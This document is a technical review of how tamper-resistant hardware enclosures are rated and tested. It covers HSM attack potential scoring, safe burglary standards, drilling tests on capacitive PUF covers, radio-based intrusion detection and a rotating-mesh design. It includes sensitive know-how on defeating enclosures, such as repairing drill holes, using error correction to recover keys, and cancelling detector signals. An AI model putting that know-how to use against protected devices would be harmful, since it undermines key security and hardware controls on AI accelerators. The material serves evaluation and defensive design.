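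Version 5.0 came out in May 2026. PCI SSC's list of its main changes includes stronger cryptography, source code review and new rules for HSMs in the cloud, but no change to the pass marks. PCI SSC's *Extension of PCI PTS HSM v4 Security Requirements* (2026) says vendors get at least twelve months in which the old and new versions overlap, so laboratories can probably still test against version 4.0 in December 2026.

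The new version may also treat controlled environments differently. Vendors have been able to restrict an HSM to these environments, where some attacks would not be possible. Laboratories still had to describe those attacks and mark the steps that the site's controls would prevent, according to PCI SSC's *PTS HSM Security Requirements Version 3 Technical Frequently Asked Questions*. PCI SSC's *Request for Comments PCI PTS HSM v5.0* explains that the draft of version 5.0 no longer counts a controlled environment as a factor in physical attacks. If the final text kept that change, the site's controls no longer add points to the score for a physical attack.

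PIN terminals in shops generally have a lower pass mark, although strangers can get at them more easily. One reason may be that a shop terminal handles far fewer PINs than a bank's HSM. For one requirement in version 5 of the terminal rules, the consultancy Grant Thornton New Zealand (2025) gives thresholds of 20 points in total and 10 for exploitation for most devices, but 26 and 13 for card readers that work with PIN entry in software. These thresholds may be out of date, because PCI SSC has since changed 59 requirements in version 7.0, which Malone announced in *Just Published* (2025).

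### Ratings for safes and secure rooms

Burglary ratings also measure effort, usually in minutes. The American testing company UL rates safes by net working time, which counts only the time testers spend attacking the safe. A safe rated TL-15 withstands 15 minutes of attack with common hand and power tools, and one rated TL-30 withstands 30 minutes.

The European standard for safes and strongrooms, EN 1143-1, also takes account of the tools. Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) reproduces the 2012 edition, which calculates a resistance value as

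V = (t × c) + B

Here t is the total working time in minutes, c is the highest coefficient of any tool used, and B is the sum of the fixed values for all the tools. The coefficient runs from 5 per minute for the lightest category to 35 for the heaviest, and represents noise, smoke and other effects that could give a burglar away. The fixed value represents how hard a tool is to obtain, carry and operate. The result is in resistance units.

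Suppose a team takes ten minutes to make an opening with an electric tool that has a coefficient of 10 and a fixed value of 25, plus an accessory with a fixed value of 4. The resistance value is 10 × 10 + 25 + 4 = 129 units. For this kind of opening, a Grade IV safe needs at least 120 units and a Grade V safe needs 180, so this attack would allow Grade IV. If heavier tools with a coefficient of 15 and fixed values totalling 50 could make the same opening in four minutes, the value would be 15 × 4 + 50 = 110, and the safe would drop to Grade III. Testers therefore have to find the combination that gives the lowest value, which is not always the fastest. A newer edition, iTeh's *Secure storage units* (2019), has replaced the 2012 text, so some of these values may have changed.

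In Britain, BRE Global's *LPS 1175* (2020) rates tools and time separately. A letter from A to H indicates the tool kit and the number of attackers, one for A to E and two for F to H. A number from 1 to 20 gives the minimum delay in minutes. A product rated F5 resists two people with the F kit for at least five minutes. BRE Global thinks buyers are more likely to get ten minutes against this threat from two F5 barriers, one behind the other, than from a single F10 barrier. The standard does not cover chemical attacks or explosives, and it covers electrical manipulation only as far as the listed tools allow.

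A safe usually only has to delay burglars until help arrives, and the Singapore Police Force's *Guidelines on Forced Entry Protection* describes the purpose of such products the same way. Someone with a stolen HSM can attack it in a private workshop without guards interrupting, so the timescales are longer. The longest delay in LPS 1175, 20 minutes, would earn no points for elapsed time in the ENISA table, where the first point requires at least an hour.

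Safes and HSMs also differ in what counts as access. Under EN 1143-1, partial access to a safe requires an opening large enough for a test block, such as a cylinder 125 mm across, because a burglar has to get the contents out. A smaller hole can be enough for an HSM, because an attacker can extract a key through a wire. In both cases, a hole too small to reach anything valuable does not count.

Burglary ratings also leave out the work of finding the attack. EN 1143-1 testers receive the manufacturer's drawings, study the safe and may practise before the measured attempt. LPS 1175 likewise assumes that intruders know the product fully, according to the trade magazine Counter Terror Business. Both ratings are therefore closer to the exploitation part of an attack potential score than to the total.

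### Judgement and arithmetic

PCI SSC calls the evaluation of physical security "very much a value judgment", and ENISA concedes that there is no clear border between standard, specialised and bespoke equipment. A difference of one point can change a rating, as in the invented attack, and the Basic band is so narrow that one careful laboratory could easily score a product below it and another above it. Laboratories can also only score the attacks they think of. Any easier attack that they missed would lower the score, so a score is best read as an upper limit on the effort needed to defeat the product.

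The schemes have some safeguards. Evaluators must give reasons for each value, and the developer can challenge them before certification. If they cannot agree, the certification body decides. This should catch careless scoring, although a developer has little reason to complain that a score is too high. ENISA's *Minimum ITSEF requirements for security evaluations of Hardware devices with security boxes* (2023) sets minimum standards for the laboratories. PCI SSC also rules on particular cases. For example, its *PTS HSM Technical FAQs* (2021) tells laboratories to count only time and expertise when scoring communication over standard interfaces such as USB, so a vendor cannot claim points for ordinary cables and adapters.

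The results of safe tests also depend on the team's skill, as the introduction to EN 1143-1 acknowledges. The standard recommends accreditation and joint tests between laboratories. For two-handed hammers, testers count blows instead of timing the work, so a slow tester does not make the safe look stronger. A direct blow with the lighter type of hammer counts as one second.

Another objection is that the score adds unlike quantities. In the identification column, increasing the time from a day to a month adds two points, as many as moving from standard to specialised equipment. An attacker short of money would weigh these two changes very differently from one short of time. The time points also stop rising after a month, so six weeks of work scores the same as three years.

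Adding the points together can be partly justified. Going from a day to a week, or from a week to a month, multiplies the hours by about five and adds one point, so the points behave roughly like logarithms. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities, and it is reasonable to multiply hours by the hourly cost of the skill they require. This reasoning doesn't work for equipment, because its price is added to the wage bill, not multiplied by it. ENISA also doesn't derive its values this way, and it credits the lists of tools to a group of industry experts. The scores are therefore more useful for ranking similar attacks on similar devices than for estimating a budget.

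### Cheaper tools and secret designs

Scores go out of date as equipment becomes cheaper. ENISA's 2025 guidance still lists a digital oscilloscope as specialised, although many hobbyists own one. The same category includes focused ion beam machines, which can cut and rewire a chip's circuits and which few people know how to use. ENISA calls the list a guideline and lets evaluators decide each case. If the equipment in the invented attack became standard, the module would lose two points in each phase, and its score would drop from 25 to 21. Renting can also lower a score, because evaluators may have to treat bespoke equipment as specialised if an attacker can hire it.

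Evaluators respond mainly by revising the tables. ANSSI, the French certification body, did so in *JILL "Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes"* (2016), and the 2025 guidance scores samples differently from ENISA's 2023 version. PCI SSC promises to review its pass marks periodically. Certification bodies can also decide that a new technique has become established, after which evaluators may no longer award points for the effort of developing it.

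New tables don't always apply immediately, however. When ENISA published the 2025 version, the European Commission had not yet adopted it, so it was not legally binding. A new table also does not affect a product that passed under the old one unless someone evaluates the product again. PCI SSC deals with this by giving approvals an expiry date, which it can postpone. In 2026 it extended approvals under version 3 of the HSM rules, which dates from 2016, by two years to April 2028, according to the security assessor Foregenix. Approvals under version 4 now last until April 2033.

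Surveillance after certification addresses the separate risk that later products are worse than the specimens tested. BRE Global bases its certification partly on periodic audits of the manufacturer, with further tests where appropriate. These audits can reveal a thinner steel plate or a weaker lock, but they are less likely to reveal that burglars have better tools unless the testers update their own tools.

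Secrecy also raises an attack potential score. If an attacker must obtain sensitive information about the design, the score rises by three points for identification, even if the enclosure is no harder to drill. Cryptographers normally assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the key, because a single leak of the design can expose every copy of the product. In the invented attack, if the restricted documents were published, the score would fall by two points and the rating would drop to Enhanced-Basic.

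ENISA limits this credit by requiring evaluators to explain why the attacker could not replace the information with more time and expertise, and to check whether better knowledge of the device would save enough time or samples to lower the total. It also does not award points again in exploitation for information that counted in identification, because the second attacker has the script. Some credit is arguably justified because discovering a hidden layout takes work, but it is valid only while the information stays secret, and the rating does not show how many of its points depend on secrecy.

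### The cost of attacking thousands of devices

Attack potential describes the first successful attack, and the PCI rules explicitly set their pass marks for "identification and initial exploitation". An attacker with many identical devices has to identify the attack only once. In the invented example, the expert spends up to 180 hours finding the attack and up to 40 hours carrying it out each time. At those limits, one key takes 220 hours of labour and a thousand keys take 40,180, or about 40 each. Identification accounts for less than half a percent of the labour for a thousand keys, but for 13 of the example's 25 points.

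Some of the exploitation points also fall when an attacker targets many devices. The attacker can buy the equipment once and reuse it, and four of the twelve points are for obtaining an operational sample. An attacker trying to break the controls on their own AI accelerators, the case that concerns Petrie and Aarne, already has the samples. Practice and purpose-built jigs could reduce the 40 hours further, but the evaluators have no reason to estimate by how much.

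The scheme scores the two phases separately so that users can tell how much effort an attack would take once a script is public. PCI SSC's minimum score for exploitation serves a similar purpose. A buyer who knew both subtotals and the reasons for them could roughly estimate the effort needed to attack a large stock of devices, but evaluation reports are usually confidential.

Such an estimate would also need the failure rate, which affects a score only through the number of samples. If each attempt takes 40 hours and half of the attempts trigger zeroisation, getting a key takes 80 hours and two modules on average. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, it takes 400 hours and ten modules. An enclosure that cannot stop a determined attacker from getting one key may still make it too expensive to get a thousand.

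## Drilling tests on covers that generate their own key

When an enclosure derives its key from its own mesh, researchers can measure how much of the key a drill hole destroys and whether the hole sets off an alarm. The most detailed published tests of this kind are by Immler and colleagues at a Fraunhofer institute, the Technical University of Munich and Singapore's DSO National Laboratories. They built a cover that needs no battery, aiming for physical security comparable to Level 3 of FIPS 140-2, and drilled into several specimens. The cover was an uncertified research prototype.

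### From crossed tracks to a key

The cover is a flexible circuit board about a quarter of a millimetre thick, which many commercial factories could make. One of its copper layers contains 16 long tracks, or electrodes, that carry a test signal. The layer below contains another 16, which cross the first set and pick up the signal. Copper shields on both sides keep out interference.

Wherever two electrodes cross, they form a tiny capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. Each driven electrode crosses each receiving electrode about 1,800 times, and the circuit measures these crossings together as one capacitance. With 16 electrodes of each kind, the cover has 256 capacitances. Their values depend on small irregularities in the copper that the manufacturer cannot control or reproduce.

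When the device starts, a microcontroller under the cover checks every electrode for breaks and short circuits. A signal that doesn't reach the far end of its track indicates a break, and one that appears on another track indicates a short circuit.

The next measurement produces the key. Each capacitance is about 50 picofarads, but the random part is less than 0.3% of that. To isolate it, the circuit sends equal and opposite signals through two neighbouring driven electrodes. The part common to both capacitances cancels out at the receiving electrode, leaving only their difference. Eight pairs of driven electrodes and 16 receiving electrodes give 8 × 16 = 128 differences, or nodes. The circuit also measures the 256 full capacitances, which are too predictable to use in a key but change noticeably when someone damages the mesh.

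Repeated measurements of a node never agree exactly. The microcontroller therefore quantises each difference by sorting it into one of 40 intervals, each about 500 units wide on a scale from −10,000 to +10,000, and treats the interval as a symbol. At the factory, the device records how far each value lies from the middle of its interval. It later subtracts this offset, so ordinary noise rarely pushes a value into the next interval. An error-correcting code corrects the few symbols that are still wrong, and the device uses the result as a key to decrypt its other secrets.

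While the device is running, the circuit keeps measuring to check that the electrodes are intact, that each difference stays close to its start-up value, that no difference changes suddenly, and that no absolute capacitance differs from the average by more than 15%. A failed check triggers zeroisation. The circuit uses about 0.6 watts, so a lithium battery the size of an AA cell would run it for roughly 15 hours, whereas the batteries in a battery-backed module have to last for years.

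### Measuring the damage in bits

Immler and colleagues express damage as a loss of min-entropy, a measure in bits of how hard a secret is to guess for an attacker who tries the likeliest value first. If the likeliest value has probability p, the min-entropy is

H = −log₂ p

Suppose a node can produce four symbols with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. An attacker who guesses the most likely symbol is right half the time, so the min-entropy is 1 bit. If all four symbols were equally likely, the first guess would be right a quarter of the time and the min-entropy would be 2 bits. The more familiar Shannon entropy averages over all the symbols and comes to 1.75 bits in the first case. It therefore overstates how well the secret resists a first guess.

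Most differences in the cover are close to zero, so the middle symbols are the most common. The most likely symbol has a probability of about 9%, which gives each node a min-entropy of 3.46 bits. If the nodes are independent, a hole that destroys ten of them removes 34.6 bits. An attacker who knew every other symbol would then have at most one chance in 2³⁴·⁶, or about 26 billion, of guessing the missing ones at the first attempt.

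The nodes are not quite independent, however. In a separate analysis with 32 intervals, the team estimated that one node has about 3.1 bits of Shannon entropy when the attacker knows all the nodes around it, compared with about 3.9 bits if those nodes carried no information about it. Multiplying 3.46 by the number of destroyed nodes therefore probably overstates the loss a little.

### How the team tested the covers

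The team measured each of 115 covers, all 140 mm square, at least 100 times in a temperature-controlled room to find out how random the values were. They then attacked a few with a hobby rotary tool in a drill stand.

The researchers assumed that an attacker needs holes at least 0.3 mm wide, which are sure to cut at least one driven and one receiving electrode in this mesh. They thought a real attack would need a hole of at least 0.5 mm, because the top of the cover is 7.4 mm above the circuit board and a 0.3 mm drill reaches 4.5 mm at most.

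For each attack, the researchers compared the capacitances before and after, averaging 200 readings to reduce noise. They first had to switch off the check for broken electrodes, which would otherwise have stopped the device whenever a hole cut a track, unless someone repaired the track. The results therefore show how well the rest of the design works if that check fails.

### Results of the seven attacks

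| Attack | Effect on the 128 nodes |
|---|---|
| 1. One 0.3 mm hole | 127 nodes give the wrong symbol |
| 2. One 0.3 mm hole in a different position | 47 nodes give the wrong symbol |
| 3. Two 0.3 mm holes | Nearly all nodes destroyed |
| 4. One 0.33 mm hole through two receiving electrodes | Large shifts throughout the cover |
| 5. The hole from attack 1, widened to 0.33 mm | Less disruption than in attack 1, but some nodes still off by almost 4,000 units |
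| 6. One 5 mm hole, repaired | 18 nodes destroyed |
| 7. One 0.3 mm hole, repaired | 8 nodes destroyed |

The absolute capacitances also changed clearly in all seven attacks.

The layout guarantees a minimum amount of damage from an unrepaired hole. A driven electrode affects 16 nodes and a receiving electrode affects eight, with one node in common, so cutting one of each destroys at least 16 + 8 − 1 = 23 nodes, or about 80 bits at 3.46 bits per node. The first two attacks did more damage because the severed pieces of track also disturbed other nodes.

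Repairs reduced the damage considerably. The cover still lost 18 nodes, or 62 bits, to the 5 mm hole, but only eight, or about 28 bits, to the 0.3 mm hole. A computer that tries a billion keys a second would need roughly 180 years for 62 bits, and a thousand such computers would need about two months. For 28 bits, one computer would need a fraction of a second. Immler and colleagues concede that guessing the missing values is feasible in both cases, but say they know of no way to get at the measurements through such a small repaired hole.

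After the smaller repair, the protection came almost entirely from the alarm. The device would have detected the wrong symbols and the change in the absolute capacitances, and would not have started normally. But the key does not depend on the absolute capacitances, so they offer no protection against an attacker who can disable the alarm or read the 128 differences before the device reacts. The researchers argue that disabling the alarm without destroying more of the mesh would be difficult, because the alarm logic sits in a complex chip under the cover. They also suggest deriving the key partly from the absolute values in a later design, which would make the key harder to recover after this kind of damage.

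### Error correction can help the attacker too

An error-correcting code does not distinguish between values shifted by heat and values shifted by a drill. Immler and colleagues expected heat to spoil fewer than about five nodes and had not yet chosen a code when they published.

Suppose a designer chooses a Reed–Solomon code, a common type, that can correct any five wrong symbols. The same code can fill in ten missing symbols if their positions are known, and an attacker can see where the hole is. After an unrepaired 0.3 mm hole, the attacker could use the code to recover ten of the 23 missing symbols and would have to guess only the other 13, or 45 bits instead of 80. After the repaired 0.3 mm hole, the attacker could recover all eight missing symbols and would have nothing left to guess.

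The loss of min-entropy is a useful measure of how much damage a particular hole does, and it allows comparisons between designs with the same kind of mesh. The security of the key also depends on how much of that damage the error-correcting code repairs.

### Heat, ageing and X-rays

The more a cover's values vary with temperature, the more error correction it needs. Immler and colleagues tested three covers with one measuring circuit between −20 and +60 °C. After the software compensated for the average shift within each group of nodes, the values in one representative group drifted by less than 130 units. The team made the intervals wide enough to absorb this drift and considered the problem solved.

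A later, less reassuring analysis of the same measurements, *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022), found that most nodes changed by up to 700 units between 20 and 60 °C, even after compensation. The largest change was 1,500 units, or three intervals. By Immler and colleagues' formula for interval width, intervals would have to be about 1,650 units wide to absorb a change of 700. The min-entropy per node would then drop to about 1.9 bits, and 23 destroyed nodes would account for 43 bits instead of 80. Instead of widening the intervals, Garb and colleagues limited their own design to temperatures from 5 to 35 °C, a range not much wider than the IBM 4765's operating range.

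The ageing test went better. The team repeatedly heated covers to 110 °C in dry air and exposed them to 90 °C in humid air. Most values then returned to within 30 units of their starting points. The exceptions were in the flaps, which had no resin or coating to hold them in place. The team left the measuring circuit out of this treatment, so the test doesn't show how the electronics age.

The team also tried to read the cover without damaging it. Their X-ray scanner, a model for inspecting circuit boards, showed the tracks in two and three dimensions, even through the copper shield, but they could not work out any of the capacitances from the images. Each capacitance combines contributions from about 1,800 track crossings, so small errors in measuring the crossings would add up, though a better scanner might do more. The images do reveal the layout, which is the same on every specimen, unlike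 that of the Gore envelope.

### How far the drilling results can be trusted

The covers' designers did the drilling tests themselves. They knew the design better than an outsider would, and they published unfavorable results, including the 28-bit case. But designers may overlook the same attacks in testing that they overlooked when designing, and no independent laboratory repeated the work.

The statistics came from 115 covers, but the seven attacks used six at most, because the fifth reused the cover from the first. The team also needed several tries to carry out some of the attacks as intended, and did not report the failed tries in detail. The small number of attacks matters less for unrepaired holes, because the geometry means a 0.3 mm drill has to cut two electrodes. But the outcome of a repair depends on skill, and there were only two repairs. An alarm that missed 77% of repaired holes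 would still catch both about one time in twenty.

Several simplifications favoured the attacker. For the 5 mm hole, the researchers exposed the target chip in advance, left out the heatsink that would have been in the way, and did part of the repair before they mounted the cover. They chose where to drill the repaired 0.3 mm hole using the cover's actual values, which a real attacker would not know. None of the covers had the hard resin that the team planned for a finished device.

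Other choices favoured the cover. The team did not try to remove it in one piece because they judged this impractical, and they said chemical solvents were outside their expertise. They also lacked the equipment for another type of repair, which they thought might reduce the change in the absolute capacitances. That change revealed both repaired holes, so the untested repair is probably the most important gap in the tests. A well-funded laboratory would have better tools, and nobody has published what it could do to this cover.

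The team also did not complete an attack by extracting a key from a working device, so there is no basis for an attack potential score. They compared capacitance readings from before and after the drilling, so they did not measure how quickly a running device would erase its secrets. One full set of capacitance differences takes about 38 milliseconds to measure without averaging, and the check for broken electrodes is faster.

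### From envelope to complete module

The cover followed B-TREPID, an enclosure that Immler and others presented in 2018. B-TREPID is a flexible envelope of 18.5 by 9 cm that wraps around a whole device, whereas the cover protects one side of a circuit board and needs a second cover for the other. The envelope required a customised manufacturing process. The cover uses standard flexible circuit boards, which make it easier to produce, but Immler and colleagues acknowledge that the standard materials also make it easier to repair. They recommend special materials, like those of the Gore envelope, for future versions.

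B-TREPID has the same 16 by 16 grid of electrodes. Using data from 50 envelopes, Garb and colleagues estimated its maximum entropy at about 560 bits and the loss from a 0.3 mm hole at 80 bits, the same as for the cover. The two designs respond similarly to heat and drilling, but the cover's values span a wider range.

Engineers next worked on combining the parts into one product. The first circuit was accurate but large, so they developed a chip of about 5 by 5 mm that fits inside the envelope and can measure more than 128 nodes, 16 at a time. *Capacitive Multi-Channel Security Sensor IC for Tamper-Resistant Enclosures* describes this chip. *FORTRESS*, a 2021 paper by Garb, Obermaier and others, deals with integrating the envelope, the sensor and the key management. A module of this kind can generate a new key after delivery, so it does not have to be shipped with the secrets it will use.

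The small chip is faster than the original circuit but less accurate. Garb and colleagues based their 2022 security analysis on data from the original circuit, so a module with the chip may have noisier values and need more error correction than the published figures indicate.

### What a damaged cover gives away

That 2022 analysis addresses the problem that error correction also helps the attacker. It uses the wiretap channel, Aaron Wyner's 1975 model of eavesdropping on a communication line. In his original version, the eavesdropper receives a noisier copy of the message than the intended recipient does. The sender can therefore choose a code that the recipient can decode but the eavesdropper cannot.

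For an enclosure, the message goes from the device at the factory to the same device at a later start-up. Noise and temperature slightly change the later measurement. An attacker who has drilled through the cover gets a measurement that is also changed by the damage. Garb and colleagues found that heating the cover to 60 °C increased the standard deviation of the values by about 200 units, while drilling increased it by almost 800. A designer can therefore use a code that corrects the effects of heat but not those of drilling.

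The scheme uses a polar code, which turns the 128 nodes into 128 coded positions, some very reliable and others hardly usable. Positions that nobody can read reliably hold a fixed value, those that even the attacker can read hold random symbols, and those that only the undamaged device can read hold the secret.

Two formulas describe the result. If n positions are reliable for the device and each holds one of q symbols, the length of the secret in bits is

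H(secret) = n × log₂ q

The uncertainty that remains for the attacker is

H(attacker) = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of a symbol given what the attacker has measured, and the sum covers every possible symbol in each of the n positions. A position the attacker can read adds 0 bits, and one with eight equally likely symbols adds 3 bits. The paper gives only one term per position and defines p as an error rate. That version could not exceed 54 bits for 102 positions, so the published values only make sense if the sum covers all the symbols.

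The main result uses eight intervals and 102 reliable positions. Each position contributes three bits, so the secret is 306 bits long, of which the attacker has about 100 bits left to guess. At 20 °C, the device fails to recover its key one to four times per million start-ups, depending on the decoding method. The table shows how the result changes with the number of intervals and the error rate the designer accepts for each position.

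| Intervals | Accepted error rate per position | Length of secret | Left for the attacker to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 10,000 | 336 bits | 131 bits |
| 8 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 306 bits | 100 bits |
| 32 | 1 in 10,000 | 345 bits | 99 bits |
| 32 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 290 bits | 59 bits |

A more reliable device is therefore easier to attack. Finer intervals do not help either. Each symbol then holds more information, but noise shifts more of the values, so the code has to correct more errors.

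These figures come from 100,000 simulated covers based on the earlier measurements, not from new drilling. The simulated attack drills a 0.25 to 0.3 mm hole that destroys at least one driven and one receiving electrode. The repaired hole that caused the loss of only eight nodes would leave the attacker much less to guess. The 100 bits are also Shannon entropy, which is an average, so they are a weaker guarantee than 100 bits of min-entropy.

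### Why 128 nodes may be too few

Maringer and Hiller (2025), in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, calculated what the best possible code could achieve. They assume that a 0.3 mm hole destroys 23 of the 128 nodes, or 18%, that the attacker knows which ones, and that the rest still work. Their "digital attacker" makes one small hole and gets a single copy of the device's own measurements. For this attacker, the greatest amount of secure key per node is

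C = I × p

where I is the number of bits that a new measurement of a node has in common with the original one, and p is the share of nodes that the hole destroys. With eight intervals, I cannot be more than 3 bits, so C is at most about 0.54 bits per node and 69 bits for the whole cover. The same figure follows from simple counting, since the attacker lacks 23 symbols of 3 bits each. Maringer and Hiller cite a recommendation of at least 120 bits from Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, and a cover with 128 nodes falls well short of it.

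This figure is also lower than the 100 bits that Garb and colleagues reported for the same number of nodes and intervals. Part of the difference may come from the assumed damage, since Garb and colleagues modelled shifts across the whole cover. Real holes often disturb more than 23 nodes, as in the first two drilling attacks, but a hole would have to make at least 34 nodes completely unreadable to leave 100 bits. The lower figure is safer to rely on because the layout guarantees the loss of only 23 nodes. Maringer and Hiller also prove that earlier schemes cannot reach the required security unless the stored correction data leak information about the secret.

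In a practical scenario with eight intervals, they find that 128-bit security requires at least 459 nodes and that 1,400 would be enough. The 1,400 nodes would also be enough against an "analog attacker", who drills several holes and measures the mesh directly with perfect precision. They assume that this attacker destroys 36% of the nodes, a figure they reached by doubling the digital attacker's share rather than by testing. They recommend designing the hardware so that such measurements are impossible.

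Making the same grid larger might not be enough. A grid of 54 by 54 electrodes would have 1,458 nodes, but a 0.3 mm hole might destroy only 80 of them, or about 5%. The calculation for 1,400 nodes assumes that a hole destroys 18%, so a designer would have to repeat it for the new layout, ideally with drilling results from covers of that size.

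## Tests of enclosures that sense intrusion by radio or movement

A mesh has to cover every surface an attacker could drill through, which is difficult for a whole server because it needs fans and openings for cooling. Two research groups have built detectors that don't need a dense mesh. One group fills a metal case with radio waves and looks for changes in how they travel. The other spins a coarse mesh around the computer, so an attacker has to stop the mesh or move with it.

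### Radio waves inside a metal case

In *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021), Staat, Tobisch and colleagues put two antennas inside a metal case. One transmits, and the other receives the signal after it bounces off the walls, boards and cables. The strength of the received signal at many frequencies is characteristic of that case and its contents, so inserting a needle, adding a chip or moving a cable changes it.

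The device records a reference reading while the case is intact and compares later readings with it. If a is the current signal strength at one frequency and b is the reference strength, the deviation is

d = 1 − 2ab / (a² + b²)

The value of d is 0 when the two strengths are equal, about 0.005 when they differ by 10%, and 0.2 when one is double the other. The device averages d over all frequencies and raises the alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. Because d depends only on the ratio of the two strengths, frequencies with a weak signal count as much as those with a strong one.

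To make the simulated attacks repeatable, a robot lowered metal needles, 0.1 to 2 mm thick, through pre-drilled holes in the lid. In an empty aluminium box of 60 × 31 × 11 cm, a 0.3 mm needle began to register at a depth of about 10 mm, and its effect grew roughly in proportion to depth. The team could reliably detect even a 0.1 mm needle at a depth of 16 mm.

Detection is poor within about a quarter of a wavelength of the walls, or 0.8 to 3.5 cm at these frequencies. Intrusion is easiest to detect in an empty box, because the waves bounce around in it for longest. When the team added a mat that absorbs radio waves, the needle's effect shrank, but a 0.3 mm needle at 45 mm was still detectable at every hole.

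### Ten days on a running server

The more realistic test used a working Dell server measuring 45 × 76 × 9 cm. The robot could reach the interior through 170 holes, but nearly a third of them led to a region that the antennas covered poorly. The team excluded that region, which they said would need more antennas, and tested 117 positions with a 1 mm needle at a depth of 40 mm.

During the ten-day trial, the processor alternated between idling and full load, and its temperature varied by more than 20 °C. The radio readings rose and fell with the load and jumped when fans started. To reduce these effects, the team first took 300 readings under random loads and discarded the 30% of frequencies that varied most. This step requires no simulated attacks, so a manufacturer could do it for every server.

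With the threshold just high enough to avoid false alarms, a laboratory instrument detected the needle at 114 to 116 of the 117 positions. Radio chips that cost less than $5 detected it at 90 to 108. If the badly covered region counts as missed, the better result falls to about two-thirds of the positions the robot could reach.

The team chose the threshold to fit the trial's own data, so the absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, ten days without a false alarm would not rule out an average of one every 3.3 days, since at that rate one ten-day trial in twenty would have none. The trial also did not include the cold, humidity and shocks of shipping.

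The prototype was fairly slow, though Staat and colleagues had not tried to optimise its speed. One reading took 250 milliseconds with the laboratory instrument and 700 with the cheap chips, compared with 38 for a full set of readings from the capacitive cover that Immler and colleagues drilled. Petrie and Aarne expect active sensing to respond on a timescale closer to milliseconds.

The set-up made the attacks easier in some ways than they would be in practice. A real attacker might have to drill into a running server, and the drilling could itself disturb the radio waves. But the robot probed only from above, and the underside of the main circuit board is probably in the insensitive zone near the bottom of the case.

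### A programmable reflecting surface

Shaygan Tabar, Kortz and colleagues (2025) added a circuit board with 64 small reflectors to a desktop computer in a follow-up study, *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*. Each reflector has two states, whose reflected waves are half a cycle apart. Switching the reflectors changes the radio pattern inside the case, and the device stores a reference reading for each setting it uses. The team tested 250 positions with a 0.3 mm needle at a depth of 20 mm.

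One aim was to use less of the radio spectrum, because the original design needs a 7 GHz band, which may conflict with frequency allocation rules. With the full band, the detector missed none of the 250 needles. With a 20 MHz band and the surface in one fixed setting, it missed 77%, because each needle position affects only certain frequencies. Fifty random settings of the surface at the same centre frequency gave miss rates between 36% and 70%.

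The team also found that it could choose a good setting without simulating attacks, by making the received signal as weak as possible. Many reflections then cancel each other out, and a small disturbance upsets that cancellation. Settings chosen this way were among the better ones, but even the best random setting missed more than a third of the needles.

The surface also helps against an attacker who transmits a signal to cancel out the needle's effect. Someone with an exact replica of the computer might be able to work out this effect, which Staat and colleagues had assumed nobody could do. When the 2025 team simulated the attack using recorded measurements, the attacker's signal largely hid the needles if the attacker knew the setting of the surface. If the setting was random and secret, the attacker could only send an average correction. At a bandwidth of 320 MHz, which the newest Wi-Fi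 standard also uses, the detector then missed fewer than 10% of the needles.

All the needles in the 2025 tests were metal too. Staat and colleagues had already suggested that a plastic probe with a very thin wire or a small metal tip would disturb the waves less and needed careful study. Nobody seems to have published detection rates for such probes, so there is little evidence of how well the enclosures would detect them.

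### Missed attacks and false alarms

Readings from an intact computer are never identical, so the designer must decide how large a deviation triggers the alarm. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues measured the resulting trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms using a 20 MHz band, both with a fan off and with it on. The percentages for random settings are averages over 50 settings.

| Surface setting | Fan | Threshold | False alarms | Missed needles |
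|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Off | Set with fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Random | On | Set with fan off | 83% | 7% |
| Random | On | Set with fan on | 0% | 77% |
| Optimised | Off | Set with fan off | 0% | 25% |
| Optimised | On | Set with fan off | 2.4% | 20% |
| Optimised | On | Set with fan on | 0% | 23% |

With random settings, switching on the fan reduced the share of missed needles from 24% to 7%, but only because the alarm went off most of the time, with or without a needle. Raising the threshold stopped the false alarms, but the detector then missed three-quarters of the needles.

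For the optimised setting, the team searched for a pattern of reflections that varied as little as possible while the fan was running. This almost eliminated the fan's effect. The detector still missed more than a fifth of the needles, about as many as with the fan off.

The 2.4% false-alarm rate would also be far too high in use, because it applies to each reading. A device that takes four readings a second takes about 126 million a year, so limiting it to one false alarm a year would require a rate of about one in 126 million. No trial of this size could confirm a rate that low. The designer could require several suspicious readings in a row before raising an alarm, but this would give an attacker more time.

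The team tested its two main improvements separately. The defence against a cancelling signal uses random settings, but the defence against fan noise needs a carefully chosen setting. The team suggests finding many good settings and switching between them at random, but had not yet tried this.

### A mesh in motion

*Can't Touch This* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2022) proposes an inertial HSM, in which a mesh rotates around a stationary computer. The mesh can be coarse and made from ordinary circuit boards, because an attacker would have to work on it while it moves. A sensor on the rotating part measures acceleration and triggers zeroisation if the mesh slows down.

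The acceleration is

a = ω² × r

where ω is the speed of rotation in radians per second and r is the distance from the axis. At 1000 revolutions per minute (rpm) and 10 cm from the axis, it is about 110 g, or 110 times normal gravity. People can tolerate roughly 20 g for a few seconds, so nobody could ride along with the mesh and work on it by hand.

A machine might be able to attack the moving mesh. It would have to match the mesh's speed to within about 50 parts per million to stay over the same 5 mm of mesh for ten seconds. It would also have to disable part of the mesh by remote control while withstanding the same acceleration as the mesh. Götte and Scheuermann consider such a machine infeasible because even ordinary soldering takes so much manual skill, but they did not test this judgement.

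The mesh only has to pass over each part of the computer once per revolution, so it can be made of narrow strips with gaps for air. This could remove a serious limit on conventional HSMs, whose heat has to escape through resin. The researchers estimate that 5 mm of thermally conductive resin over an area of 5 × 5 cm limits a processor to about 30 watts, while a good air cooler could theoretically handle 600 watts.

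### Measurements on the spinning prototype

The prototype has room for one or two Raspberry Pis, computers about the size of a bank card. A small drone motor turns the mesh, a lamp shining on solar cells powers the monitoring circuit, and infrared light carries the data. The prototype vibrated, but the mesh exceeded 1000 rpm when the prototype was clamped to a workbench, and the power and data links kept working.

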